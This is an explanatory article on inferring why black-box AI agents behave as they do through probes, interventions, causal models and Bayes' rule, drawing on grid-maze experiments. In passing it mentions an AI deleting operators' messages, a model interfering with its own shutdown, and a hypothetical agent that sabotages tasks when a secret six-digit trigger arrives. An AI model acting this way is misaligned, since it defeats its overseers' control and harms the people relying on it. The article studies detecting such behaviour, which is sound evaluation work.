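# Causal induction for black-box agents: finding out why an agent behaves as it does from probes and responses

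## Black boxes, agents and causes

Causal induction for black-box agents is a method for finding out why an artificial agent behaves as it does. An analyst changes the agent's situation, records how it responds, and infers which features of the situation cause the behaviour. A probe is an input or situation that the analyst chooses in order to see the response. The agent is called a black box because the analyst uses only its inputs and outputs, not its internal state. The aim is to find a behavioural mechanism, which is a statement of cause and effect that connects the situation to the behaviour without describing the neural network in between. An example is "this agent turns towards the reward, wherever the reward lies".

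A log of past behaviour shows what an agent did in the situations it met. The frequencies in the log would be enough if deployment only repeated those situations, but deployment brings new ones, and what the agent does in them depends on why it acted as it did before. Suppose an AI system deletes a message that its operators needed. The cause could be conflicting instructions, a misunderstanding or a deliberate attempt to work against its operators. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* uses this case to argue for changing the situation and checking whether the deletions change with it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the paper that page is based on, gives a harder case, in which one model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models do. Its training may have weakened a tendency towards self-preservation,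 or made it less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. Both explanations fit the shutdown record, but they predict different behaviour when the model faces a threat other than a shutdown.

The term "black box" came out of radar research in the Second World War, and researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, turned it into a general problem. In January 1951 Norbert Wiener, whose 1948 book had given the field its name, discussed at the Burden Neurological Institute how to feed inputs to a box of unknown contents, observe the outputs, and deduce a machine that performs equally well. W. Ross Ashby recorded the discussion in his journal and later devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to black boxes. In that book he also repeated Claude Shannon's point that indefinitely many different circuits can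 produce the same external behaviour, so probing a box cannot settle which parts it has. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal models with a notation that distinguishes finding a switch in some position from putting it there. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) combined black-box probing with causal models in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from the AI company DeepMind. They ran six small experiments on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal, and wrote that the method also applies to language models such as GPT-3.

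### The exchange between agent and environment

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the environment delivers an observation, oₜ, and the agent answers with an action, aₜ. The next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far, including what the agent did. In the small grid mazes of the 2021 experiments, the observation is a picture of the board and the action is one of four moves. The probability of a whole run is a product in which the two sides alternate:

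P(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …) = P(o₁) · P(a₁ | o₁) · P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · P(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

The vertical bar means "given". The factors for observations describe the environment, which the analyst usually built and understands. The factors for actions make up the agent's policy, which is unknown. Each action factor depends on the entire past, because the agent may remember any of it.

A causal explanation of an agent's behaviour is short because it names only the few features of the past that make a difference to the action. An analyst could in principle describe the agent completely by listing its action probabilities for every possible past. But an agent that chooses among four moves at each step has about a trillion possible action sequences over twenty steps, even before counting observations, and a list that long would explain nothing to a reader.

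"Agent" here means any system that fills the acting role in this exchange. DeepMind (2022) proposed a narrower, causal definition, in which agents are systems that adapt their behaviour when there is a change in how their actions influence the world. Under that definition, only an experiment can show whether a system is an agent, by changing what its actions do and checking whether its behaviour adapts. Researchers can probe a system for its behavioural mechanisms whether or not it passes that test.

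### What a simulator makes possible

An analyst who studies a robot in a street can observe each moment only once. In a simulator, a program that runs agent and environment together, the analyst can return to a moment and run it again. The code that Google DeepMind released with the 2021 report includes an *agent debugger* that stores each moment of a run as a snapshot. The snapshot holds the state of the environment, the agent's memory, its random seed, the last action and observation, and any future actions that the analyst wants to force. It leaves out the agent's learned parameters, which stay fixed. The debugger copies the memory only to restore it later, so the agent remains a black box to the analyst.

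Snapshots let the analyst reset a run to its start or to any later moment and continue it from there. The analyst can also control chance by setting the random seed, the number from which a program computes all its apparently random outcomes. Reusing a seed reproduces the same run exactly, while a series of different seeds gives repeated runs under the same conditions. The agent's behaviour rate is the share of those repeated runs in which it does a particular thing.

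Changing a state is the most important operation for causal questions. The analyst takes a snapshot, moves an object or replaces the floor, and continues the run. Forcing an action works similarly. In the debugger, the agent still receives its observation, updates its memory and picks an action. The program then replaces that action with the analyst's choice, which leaves everything upstream of the action unchanged.

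Finally, the analyst can branch a run by continuing the same snapshot twice, once as it is and once with a change. The debugger computes the agent's next seed only from its previous seed, so what the agent sees doesn't affect it. The agent therefore gets the same seed at each step in both branches, and any difference in its behavior is caused by the change.

### Causal models, interventions and confounders

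The first of the six experiments takes place in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of the stem and walks to the junction, and a reward lies at one of the two ends of the crossbar. The whole floor is either grass or sand. In the released code, a hidden variable named "world" takes the value grass or sand with equal chance and determines both the floor and the end where the reward lies. The floor therefore predicts the reward's position, although neither causes the other.

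A structural causal model writes such a situation down as a set of equations, one per variable, each saying how the variable comes about from its causes and from chance. For the maze there are four:

- World: W := grass or sand, by the toss of a fair coin
- Floor: F := the floor that matches W
- Reward: R := the end that goes with W
- Turn: T := t(F, R, U)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so changing the left-hand side does not change the right-hand side. U stands for chance in the agent's choice. The function t is the agent's rule, which the analyst does not know. It may use the floor, the reward's position, or both. Causal structure concerns whether F influences T at all, and causal strength concerns how much F shifts the probabilities of T.

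The world variable W is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither causes the other. It links floor and reward directly. It can also link reward and turn when neither causes the other. An agent that looks only at the floor will still walk to the reward, run after run, because W places the reward where the floor indicates.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Setting R to left is written do(R = left). In the model, this means replacing the equation for R with R := left and keeping the other three equations. W still determines the floor but no longer affects where the reward is. This is why P(T = left | R = left) and P(T = left | do(R = left)) can differ. The first is the probability among runs in which the reward happened to be on the left, all of which have the same floor. The second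 is the probability among runs in which the analyst put the reward on the left, half of which have the other floor.

Questions about an agent come in three kinds, and each kind demands more knowledge than the one before it:

- Association: when the reward lay on the left, how often did the agent turn left?
- Intervention: if the analyst places the reward on the left, how often will the agent turn left?
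- Counterfactual: the agent has just turned left towards the reward; would it have turned left in that same run had the reward lain on the right?

The analyst can answer the question of association from a log of ordinary runs. To answer the interventional question, the analyst moves the reward and runs the agent many times. The counterfactual question concerns one particular run and its randomness, so the analyst restores a snapshot of that run, keeps the same random seed, moves the reward and lets the agent choose again.

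Behaviour rates, even under intervention, may not determine a counterfactual. An agent that turns left in half of all runs, wherever the analyst puts the reward, may be ignoring the reward and tossing a coin to choose left or right. Or it may be tossing a coin to choose whether to turn towards the reward or away from it. In both cases, the rate of left turns is 0.5 under do(R = left) and under do(R = right). But if the reward had been on the other side in the same run, with the same coin toss, the agent would have turned the other way only in the second case.

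### Bayes' rule

An analyst rarely starts with one hypothesis about the agent's rule, and needs a way to shift belief among several as responses come in. Bayes' rule supplies it. In words: belief in a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to belief in it beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and D for the data:

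P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) the likelihood and P(H | D) the posterior. The denominator P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the rival hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to one. Causal induction infers causal relations from a limited set of observations and interventions, and here each H is a causal model of the agent. Delétang and colleagues use the rule in this prior-times-likelihood form. When the data come from an intervention, the likelihood is the probability of the agent's response given H and do(R = left), calculated from the altered equations. The analyst's choice of where to put the reward is not evidence about the agent, so the probability of that choice does not enter the likelihood.

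In a made-up example of Bayes' rule applied to the maze, an analyst assigns a prior of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that the agent follows the floor and that it follows the reward. Either kind of agent carries out its rule in 99 runs out of 100. When the agent reaches the reward in an ordinary run, the likelihood is 0.99 under both hypotheses, so the posteriors stay at 0.5, and a thousand more such runs would not change them. The analyst then moves the reward to the end opposite the one the floor indicates, and the agent still walks to the reward. That response has probability 0.99 if the agent follows the reward and 0.01 if it follows the floor, so this single probe raises the posterior for the reward hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.99. The result is still a degree of belief rather than proof, because causal discovery is a form of induction.

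### The grass-sand maze

Delétang and colleagues put two trained agents, A and B, into the maze. When the researchers only observed them, with floor and reward linked as usual, both agents reached the reward with a probability of about 0.99, so there was no reason to prefer either. The researchers then set the reward's position independently of the floor. With the reward on the left, agent B went left with probability 0.996 and agent A with probability 0.536.

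The four combinations of floor and reward explain the difference. In the table, "floor points left" means the floor is the one that usually comes with a reward on the left.

| Floor points | Reward lies | Occurs in ordinary runs | An agent that follows the floor turns | An agent that follows the reward turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | left | left |
| left | right | no | left | right |
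| right | left | no | right | left |
| right | right | yes | right | right |

The two rules lead to different turns only in the middle rows, and ordinary runs never contain those rows. An observer could collect a million logs without meeting one. The same gap appears in the adjustment formula, the standard recipe for computing the effect of an intervention from observed frequencies:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

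The sum takes the agent's behaviour on each of the two floors with the reward on the left, and weights it by how common that floor is. One of the two terms can't be estimated from the observations, because no runs had that combination of floor and reward position. The other term is about 0.99, with a weight of one half. Since the missing probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the observations only narrow the answer to a range from roughly 0.5 to roughly 1. Agents A and B turned out to lie near opposite ends of that range.

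If both floors came up equally often, the formula implies from A's 0.536 that A found the left-hand reward in only about 8% of the runs where the floor pointed right. B found it in at least 99% of such runs. A may respond slightly to the reward, or the floors may have been drawn unevenly. Either way, the floor almost entirely determines what A does at the junction.

Delétang and colleagues hold that pure observation cannot answer any of their six questions. For this maze as they set it up, that is right, largely because the floor and the reward's position are perfectly correlated. The code has a setting for how often the reward lies at its usual end. At 1.0, the default, the middle rows of the table stay empty. At 0.9, one ordinary run in ten would fall into them, and an observer who had recorded the floor could fill in the formula without intervening. That observer would have to know that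 the floor was the variable to record. An analyst who intervenes on the reward doesn't need to know this, because the intervention removes every influence that used to set the reward's position, including influences nobody has thought of. At 0.5, the reward's position is random with respect to the floor, just as treatment is random with respect to patients' characteristics in a randomised medical trial.

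As a further precaution, the released code changes when a run ends. In the ordinary maze, a run ends only when the agent reaches the reward, so an agent that took the wrong turn could walk back and still succeed. In the version with unlinked floor and reward, the run ends when the agent reaches either end of the crossbar, so an agent that takes the wrong turn can't go back for the reward. Without this change, counting rewards could have made a floor-following agent look competent even under intervention.

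The 2021 report is inconsistent about which floor goes with which end. Its text pairs sand with left, but its results table has agent A going left on grass. The released code agrees with the text, since it puts the sand world's reward at the north end, which is on the left for an agent walking in from the west. The mismatch affects the label on A's habit but not the comparison of 0.536 with 0.996.

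Training could produce an agent like A. As long as floor and reward go together, following the floor earns exactly as much reward as following the reward, so the training signal does not favour the rule that the designers had in mind. The agent's success rate in these mazes therefore cannot show that A would miss the reward about half the time in a maze where the two no longer go together.

The intervention on the reward shows that the reward's position hardly affects A's turn, but it does not by itself show that the floor does. An agent that turned at random could also produce a rate of 0.536, but it could not have found the reward at the rate of 0.99 seen in ordinary runs. Something that varies with the hidden world variable must therefore be guiding A. In this maze the floor is the only visible candidate, but in a richer environment the light, the walls or a sound might vary along with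 it. To test the floor's effect directly, the analyst would leave the reward alone, set do(F = sand) and do(F = grass) in turn, and see whether A's turn changes with the floor.

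## Why causal structure must be induced and cannot be deduced

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Delétang and colleagues also tested the floor in this way. Agent A turned left with probability 0.996 on one floor and right with probability 0.987 on the other, while agent B went each way about half the time on either. These figures come from a thousand runs, so they are strong evidence that the floor drives A's turn and has little effect on B's. They don't guarantee what A will do in a longer maze, in a maze with a third kind of floor, or even on its next run in the same maze.

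Causal structure cannot be deduced because the premises of a deduction guarantee its conclusion, and no set of recorded responses guarantees one explanation of an agent's behavior. The analyst has to use induction, ranking the several explanations that fit the evidence. Delétang and colleagues also class the discovery of causal structure as induction, and they write that the analyst must keep several plausible explanations under consideration. Their claim that induction problems "do not have right or wrong answers" is too strong, because A's trained network determines whether the floor drives A's turn, even if the analyst cannot deduce the answer from A's responses.

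Causal structure must be induced for several reasons, and an analyst who gets around one still faces the others. Every investigation uses a finite number of probes. Different causal structures can produce the same observations. Agents respond partly by chance, and the experiments themselves rest on assumptions.

### Finite probing: Moore's theorem

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore published a study of sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. Such a machine receives one input symbol at a time, moves to a new state that depends on the symbol and its present state, and gives an output. The experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. Moore proved that for any such machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same responses in that experiment, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the first.

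Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains why finite observation can establish a minimum number of states for a machine but not a maximum. A finite experiment reveals a finite number of transitions between states. Those transitions might be everything the machine can do, or they might be part of what a larger machine can do, with further states that the experiment never reached.

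Moore's proof covers experiments on several identical copies of a machine, all starting in the same state. A simulator gives an analyst such copies, since a snapshot can be restored many times. Snapshots make probing easier, but they don't remove the limit that Moore proved.

A hypothetical agent receives digits one at a time and carries out a routine task after each. It does the tasks properly, but once the digits 4, 1, 9, 0, 2, 7 arrive in that order, it sabotages every task. There are a million possible six-digit sequences. An analyst who tries 100,000 of them at random, restarting the agent each time, has slightly less than a one in ten chance of hitting the code, and would need about three million random tries to raise that chance to 95%. Trying every sequence in turn takes at most a million tries. But if the analyst tries all million on another agent and sees no sabotage, that agent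 could still have a seven-digit code. Checking every seven-digit code would take ten million more tries, and any finite search leaves longer codes untested.

The theorem shows that hidden codes are possible, but gives no reason to think they are common. An analyst may judge, with good reason, that nothing in an agent's training could have taught it a secret six-digit code. The analyst is then ranking one hypothesis above another on grounds other than the responses, which is induction. Fields makes a similar point about science in general. Under Moore's theorem, researchers can still build models from what they have seen and use them to design new experiments, and the only thing they cannot claim is that such a model is complete.

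Fields also infers that no finite set of observations can establish that they all came from the same system. This can matter to an analyst who probes a model through a company's servers. The company might replace the model between two probes, and identical answers to a few test questions would not prove that it hadn't.

### Different causes, same observations

Unlimited data from ordinary runs would not settle every causal question either. In one environment that Delétang and colleagues built, a blue agent and a red agent step left or right along a corridor at the same moment. One leads by choosing its direction at random, and the other copies it, apart from an occasional random step. The analyst has to find out which one is the leader.

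Write B for the blue agent's step and R for the red agent's, and suppose that the two agree nine times out of ten. If blue leads, the probability that both go left is

P(B = left) · P(R = left | B = left) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

If red leads, it is

P(R = left) · P(B = left | R = left) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The other three combinations also match, with 0.45 for both going right and 0.05 for each of the two disagreements. The match does not depend on these numbers, because any joint distribution of two variables factors in either order. A longer recording would estimate the same four probabilities more precisely, but both hypotheses would still fit them equally well. A hidden signal that both agents obey could also produce these probabilities.

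The same problem arises with three variables. Imagine a maze in which the colour of the light goes with the kind of floor, and an agent that follows the floor. Perhaps the maze program picks the light first and lays the floor to suit it, which makes a chain: light → floor → turn. Or perhaps it lays the floor first and picks a light to go with it, which makes a fork: light ← floor → turn. With l, f and t for the values of the three variables, the probabilities are

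Chain: P(l) · P(f | l) · P(t | f)

Fork: P(f) · P(l | f) · P(t | f)

Since P(l) · P(f | l) equals P(f) · P(l | f), the two products are equal for every combination of values. In both mazes, an observer who knows the floor learns nothing more about the turn from the light. But switching the light before the program lays the floor redirects the agent in the chain and has no effect on it in the fork.

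Some causal structures produce distinctive patterns in observational data. Suppose an agent stops exactly when a lamp flashes or a bell rings, and the lamp and bell operate independently. Over all runs, the flash and the ring are unrelated. But among the runs in which the agent stopped, if the lamp didn't flash, the bell must have rung. Neither a chain nor a fork with the stop in the middle produces that pattern, so an observer can rule out both. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that observation alone sometimes reveals part of the structure.

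Knowing the order of events helps further, and for agents the order is often obvious, since the floor was there before the agent turned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Results Concerning Statistical Distinguishability* gives conditions under which the order and the observed probabilities fix the causal graph uniquely, so that the analyst can deduce causes from observation. Only earlier variables may cause later ones, and every combination of values must have some chance of occurring. The graph must satisfy the causal Markov condition, under which a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its own effects. The graph must also be minimal, meaning that removing any arrow would break the Markov condition.

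The grass-sand maze fails the requirement about combinations because two of the four pairings of floor and reward never occur in ordinary runs. In other environments, the Markov condition is the one more likely to fail, generally because the analyst has left out a common cause. The order of events may also be less clear than it looks. In the corridor, the two agents step at the same time, and Delétang and colleagues warn that an analyst may even observe an effect before its cause.

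### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) arrange questions of association, intervention and counterfactual in three layers, from lowest to highest. For a particular causal model, a higher layer "collapses" into a lower one if the complete facts at the lower layer determine all the facts at the higher layer. They prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that this almost never happens, because almost any structural causal model has another that agrees with it on everything at the lower layer and disagrees with it somewhere at the higher layer.

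In one of their examples, doctors treat some patients for an illness, and two fair coins, each showing 0 or 1, stand for everything about a patient that the doctors cannot see. In one model, the first coin decides whether the patient gets the treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the other model, patients get the treatment when their two coins match, and those whose first coin shows 1 recover. A patient with a 0 followed by a 1 would also recover if treated, but under the ordinary rule nobody treats that patient because the coins don't match.

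The two models produce identical records, with a quarter of patients in each combination of treated or untreated and recovered or not. But if doctors treated everyone, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second. Treatment in the second model has a large effect on recovery but no correlation with it, the reverse of the grass-sand maze, where the reward's position correlated strongly with A's turn but had almost no effect on it.

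In the theorem, "almost never" means with probability zero. If we draw a causal model at random from all models with the same variables, using any smooth distribution (one that does not concentrate probability on particular models), the probability that the model's layers collapse is zero. A collapse is still possible, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 can be exactly one half. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a coin toss sets X, and Y copies X. The facts about observation and intervention then determine every counterfactual in that model.

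The qualification matters only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, since for every model there is another that matches all of its observed probabilities but differs in the effect of some intervention. For the step to counterfactuals, I would hesitate to read "probability zero" as "never met in practice", because engineers build systems in which one variable exactly copies another, and they don't draw those systems from a smooth distribution.

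Bareinboim and colleagues stress that an investigator who knows part of the causal graph can often answer questions about interventions from observations, for example by using the adjustment formula. The theorem only rules out answering them from observations alone, however many there are. Delétang and colleagues express the same idea with "no causes in, no causes out", a slogan from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

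An analyst with a simulator can force the red agent's step and watch the blue agent to find out which one leads, and can rerun a snapshot with the same seed to answer a counterfactual question about a particular run. Experiments can therefore distinguish between causal structures that observation alone cannot. But each layer in the theorem contains all the facts of its kind, so the interventional layer includes the effect of every possible intervention, and an actual investigation supplies only a few of these facts. The number of interventions needed to determine a whole causal graph grows with the number of variables, and Moore's theorem applies to experiments as much as to observations.

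### Chance and auxiliary assumptions

Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent turns towards the reward in 99 runs out of 100, and the agent then turns away from it. Under the hypothesis, that response had a probability of 0.01, so it is surprising but doesn't contradict the hypothesis. Twenty wrong turns in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody would keep the hypothesis after such an extremely poor fit, even though the responses still wouldn't contradict it. Bayes' rule determines how far belief should move after each noisy response.

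Even with a fixed random seed, no single run can contradict the hypothesis that an agent behaves a certain way in 99 runs out of 100, because the hypothesis does not specify which seeds produce the exceptions.

Even a deterministic hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. To predict that a reward-following agent will turn left, the analyst also has to assume that the agent can see the reward from the junction, that moving the reward changed nothing else in view, and that "left" in the log means the agent's left. If the agent turns right, the analyst can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about experiments in physics.

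A simulator makes many auxiliary assumptions easy to check. For example, the analyst can display the exact observation the agent received and confirm that it contained the reward. But each check relies on further assumptions, such as that the display is accurate, and at some point the analyst has to decide that they have checked enough.

### What a failed prediction establishes

Karl Popper held that science can do without induction. A theory entails predictions, and if one of them fails, it follows deductively that the theory is false. He is right about the logic for deterministic hypotheses about agents. For example, if the analyst trusts the auxiliary assumptions, one run that ends at the empty side refutes the hypothesis that an agent always turns towards the reward, and the analyst needs no prior probabilities to draw that conclusion.

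If an analyst knows that one of ten deterministic rules is correct, refuting nine proves the tenth. But the analyst cannot learn from responses alone that the correct rule is among the ten, because by Moore's theorem there is always some larger machine that fits the responses and is not on the list. An agent that fails an "always" hypothesis may still satisfy a "nearly always" one, which a single run cannot refute.

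Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know what it will do in new situations, and refuting one rule does not tell them. They have to rely on a hypothesis that has survived testing so far, and trusting a hypothesis because it has survived is induction.

A successful probe lets an analyst deduce a causal claim about that particular run. If the analyst branches a run and changes only the floor, and the agent turns the other way, then the floor made a difference in that run, provided that the simulator works as intended. The analyst does not need to list rival hypotheses to establish this. Likewise, one act of sabotage proves that the agent can commit sabotage. But runs that do not cover every case cannot prove a general claim, such as that the floor decides A's turn in every maze of this type, or a negative claim, such as that no input will make the agent commit sabotage. Assurances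 about safety are mostly general and negative, so they require induction.

### Assumptions that would make identification deductive

Moore's theorem concerns a completely unknown machine, but a finite experiment can be enough if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines with m and n states, started from known states, ever respond differently to the same input, they do so on some input of at most m + n − 2 symbols. We can prove this by pooling the states of both machines and grouping together those that no input of a given length can tell apart. With inputs of length zero there are at least two groups, since some outputs differ. Each additional symbol splits at least one group, until a step splits none, after which no later step will. Since m + n states can form at most m + n groups, there can be at most m + n − 2 further splits.

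An agent that always does its task properly needs only one state. The agent with the six-digit code needs seven, one for each number of code digits it has matched, from zero to six. The formula gives 1 + 7 − 2 = 6, the length of the code. An analyst who knew that an agent had at most seven states could therefore run all one million six-digit sequences and, if none led to sabotage, deduce that the agent would never commit any. If the agent might have eight states, the same proof would take ten million sequences.

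A trained agent has a limited number of possible states, but the limit is too large to be useful. An agent whose memory holds 100 numbers of 32 bits each can be in at most 2³²⁰⁰ states, a number with 964 digits. A limit small enough to use, such as twenty states, would have to be justified by induction, either from experience with similar agents or from a preference for simple explanations.

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 shows how much an investigator can achieve with a different assumption. It learns a machine that answers yes or no to every sequence of symbols. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes the two kinds of question the learner may ask a "teacher". A membership query asks for the machine's answer to one sequence, much as a probe does. An equivalence query asks whether a complete hypothesis is correct.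 If it is wrong, the teacher provides a counterexample, a sequence on which the hypothesis and the machine disagree.

The learner keeps its results in a table. Each row stands for a beginning of a sequence, each column stands for an ending, and each cell holds the machine's answer to the two joined together. Smofsky and Panangaden (2024), in *Learning Automata*, set out the procedure, which runs as follows:

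1. Start with the empty sequence as the only beginning and the only ending. Use membership queries to fill in its row, and a row for each one-symbol extension of it.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every extension has the same row as some beginning already in the main list. An extension with a new row represents a new state, so add it to the list.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that two beginnings with the same row still have the same row after the same symbol follows each. If they differ, add an ending that reveals the difference.
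4. When both checks succeed, build a machine with one state for each distinct row, and submit it as an equivalence query.
5. If the teacher returns a counterexample, add it and all its shorter beginnings to the list, and go back to the checks. If the teacher confirms the machine, stop.

L* starts on the agent with the six-digit code by trying the empty sequence and the ten single digits, where the answer "yes" means sabotage. Every answer is "no", so its first hypothesis is a machine with one state that never commits sabotage. The teacher replies with the counterexample 419027. L* adds the beginnings 4, 41, 419 and so on, finds that they give different answers when certain digits follow, and adds endings until it has seven distinct rows. The completed table has 71 rows and 6 columns, so L* needs at most 426 membership queries to recover the whole machine.

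That is far fewer than a million because the teacher's counterexample contained the code. With membership queries alone, the learner would have had to search for it. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) reports that the running time of a slightly later version of the algorithm grows polynomially with the number of states and only logarithmically with the length of the longest counterexample. That efficiency depends on having a teacher who can answer equivalence queries.

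Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a trained agent by probing it. Someone with the agent's source code might try to prove that the agent matches a hypothesis, but would then no longer be treating it as a black box. The usual substitute is to test the hypothesis on random inputs. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than one input in a thousand, the chance that 3,000 random inputs all agree with it is below 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a disagreement are good evidence that errors are rarer than that, but not proof. They provide little evidence about a code that appears once in a million inputs, and they apply only to the source of inputs that the analyst sampled, which may differ from the source in deployment.

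Deducing a causal graph from time-ordered observations also requires assumptions that the observations cannot establish. No record of a trained agent's behaviour can show that the analyst has included every common cause. In each of these cases the deduction is valid, but its premises depend on induction.

### Which parts of the work are deductive

Much of an analyst's work is still deductive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model entails the probabilities of counterfactual claims and predicts the effects of interventions. In the grass-sand maze, if both floors are equally common and an agent follows the floor in 99 runs out of 100, then under do(R = left) it turns left with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Two analysts who disagree about that figure can settle it by checking the arithmetic. Delétang and colleagues do such calculations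 with software they call a causal reasoning engine. They describe its algorithms as deductive, which is compatible with their view that finding the right model is induction.

Applying Bayes' rule is also deductive. Once the analyst has fixed the hypotheses, their priors and the likelihood of each response, the posteriors follow by arithmetic. The analyst reasons inductively when choosing which hypotheses to compare, setting their priors, and relying on the most probable hypothesis in untested situations.

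Bayes' rule can assign a high probability to a false explanation without any sign that the true one is missing from the list. Suppose an analyst compares only "follows the floor" and "follows the reward", with equal priors and the same 99% reliability, but the agent turns at random. The analyst places the reward opposite the end that the floor indicates. If the agent happens to walk to the reward, the posterior for the reward hypothesis rises to 0.99, and if it goes the other way, the posterior for the floor hypothesis does. Either way, a single probe leaves the analyst almost certain of something false. Repeating the probe would send the posteriors back and forth, which might make the analyst suspicious, but Bayes' rule cannot add the missing hypothesis.

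## Choosing variables and writing down rival hypotheses

An investigation depends heavily on the hypotheses and experiments the analyst comes up with before any calculation. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* identifies finding the right ones as the main challenge of its method, and says this takes ingenuity and can be very laborious.

The workflow in that report begins with informal exploration. The analyst puts the trained agent into a few test environments, changes things and watches what happens, to learn which questions to ask and which variables are needed to answer them. The analyst then writes down a causal model that contains all the hypotheses under test, uses it to answer the questions, and checks the answers in the simulator.

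An analyst cannot test a hypothesis on the same runs that suggested it. Suppose an agent turns left or right at random, and an analyst tries out twenty features of the maze, with ten runs for each. There is about a 35% chance that, for at least one feature, the agent will turn the same way in nine or more of the ten runs. An analyst who notices such a pattern needs fresh runs to find out whether it is real.

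### Defining the behaviour

Delétang and colleagues use the example of an analyst who wants to know whether an agent avoids lava on its way to a goal. "Avoids lava" is too vague for scoring runs, because it leaves unclear how to count an agent that walks along the edge of the lava without touching it, one that steps on it once and backs out, or one that never meets any because its shortest path leads elsewhere. A more usable definition would be "in a maze where the shortest path crosses lava and a longer path does not, the agent reaches the goal within 50 steps without stepping on lava". The definition also has to cover runs that end in neither success nor lava. An agent that stands still never touches lava, and the behaviour rate may depend on whether the analyst counts that as avoidance.

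The simplest way to check a definition is to have two people score the same runs separately. When one outcome is common, their raw agreement can make the definition look more reliable than it is. If each scorer marks 90% of runs as "avoids lava", they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs even if they assigned the marks at random. If they actually agreed on 90%, that would be only 8 of the 18 percentage points possible above chance, or 44%. The scorers should use the runs they disagreed on to rewrite the definition.

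In a grid maze, a few lines of code can score each run, and everyone who uses the code gets the same scores. People can still disagree about whether the code measures the behaviour they had in mind, so somebody should watch a sample of the scored runs.

### Choosing the variables

The analyst also has to choose which features of the situation to include. Delétang and colleagues allow features computed from the run, such as whether the agent took the left path. They also allow variables that stand for hypotheses, such as whether the agent is one that avoids lava, and the analyst can only infer the values of these.

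They add in a footnote that the variables should be logically independent if the analyst wants to be free to make any intervention. This means that fixing one variable must not settle another by definition. For example, the analyst should keep only one of "number of lava tiles on the shortest path" and "the shortest path crosses lava", because nobody can set the first to three and the second to "no". The floor and the reward's position in the grass-sand maze are logically independent, even though they always went together in ordinary runs.

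Finding good variables takes some trial and error. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, treat choosing how to represent the data as a separate search, alongside the searches for hypotheses, experiments and types of experiment. An analyst who records only whether an agent reached the reward may later need to record its route too.

Each added variable greatly increases the number of possible explanations. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 3³ = 27 graphs. Two of these are loops in which each variable causes the next. The other 25 are acyclic, meaning that no variable causes itself through a chain of others. Four variables form six pairs and 3⁶ = 729 graphs, of which 543 are acyclic. With five variables there are 29,281 acyclic graphs. These counts don't include the many different strengths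 that the arrows in each graph can have.

Knowing the order of events greatly reduces the number of possible graphs. If a variable can only cause later ones, each pair either has an arrow or doesn't, so three variables allow 8 graphs and four allow 64.

### The floor-memory maze

An analyst needs at least two explanations that predict the same ordinary behaviour, because a single explanation that fits the record has not been tested against an alternative. The second experiment by Delétang and colleagues shows how such a pair arises. An agent starts at the foot of a wide corridor, where a tile of grass or sand serves as a cue. Grass means the reward is at the left end of the crossbar ahead, and sand means it is at the right end. The agent can see only the tiles next to it, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn.

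An agent could succeed without any internal memory of the cue, although the task seems to require it. The agent could walk to the left wall as soon as it sees grass, follow that wall up the corridor, and turn left at the top because the wall is on its left. Its position would then store the information.

The model has three variables in a known order: the cue F, the side of the corridor P that the agent is on partway up, and the end T that it reaches. The ordinary runs rule out all but three of the eight possible graphs. Both agents in the experiment walked on the side that matched the cue in at least 98% of runs, so F influences P. Both nearly always reached the correct end, so at least one arrow must lead to T.

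| Hypothesis | Rule for the final turn | Ordinary runs | After a push to the opposite wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memory | T := t(F, U) | reaches the reward | still reaches the reward |
| Nearest wall | T := t(P, U) | reaches the reward | goes to the wrong end |
| Both | T := t(F, P, U) | reaches the reward | depends on which has more influence |

The researchers tested two agents, one with a memory layer in its network and one without. In ordinary runs, the agent with memory reached the correct end with probability 0.996 after either cue, and the agent without memory with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand. The researchers then let each agent see the cue and walk up the corridor, pushed it to the opposite wall near the end, and let it continue. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but the other agent's probability fell to 0.107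 after grass and 0.004 after sand.
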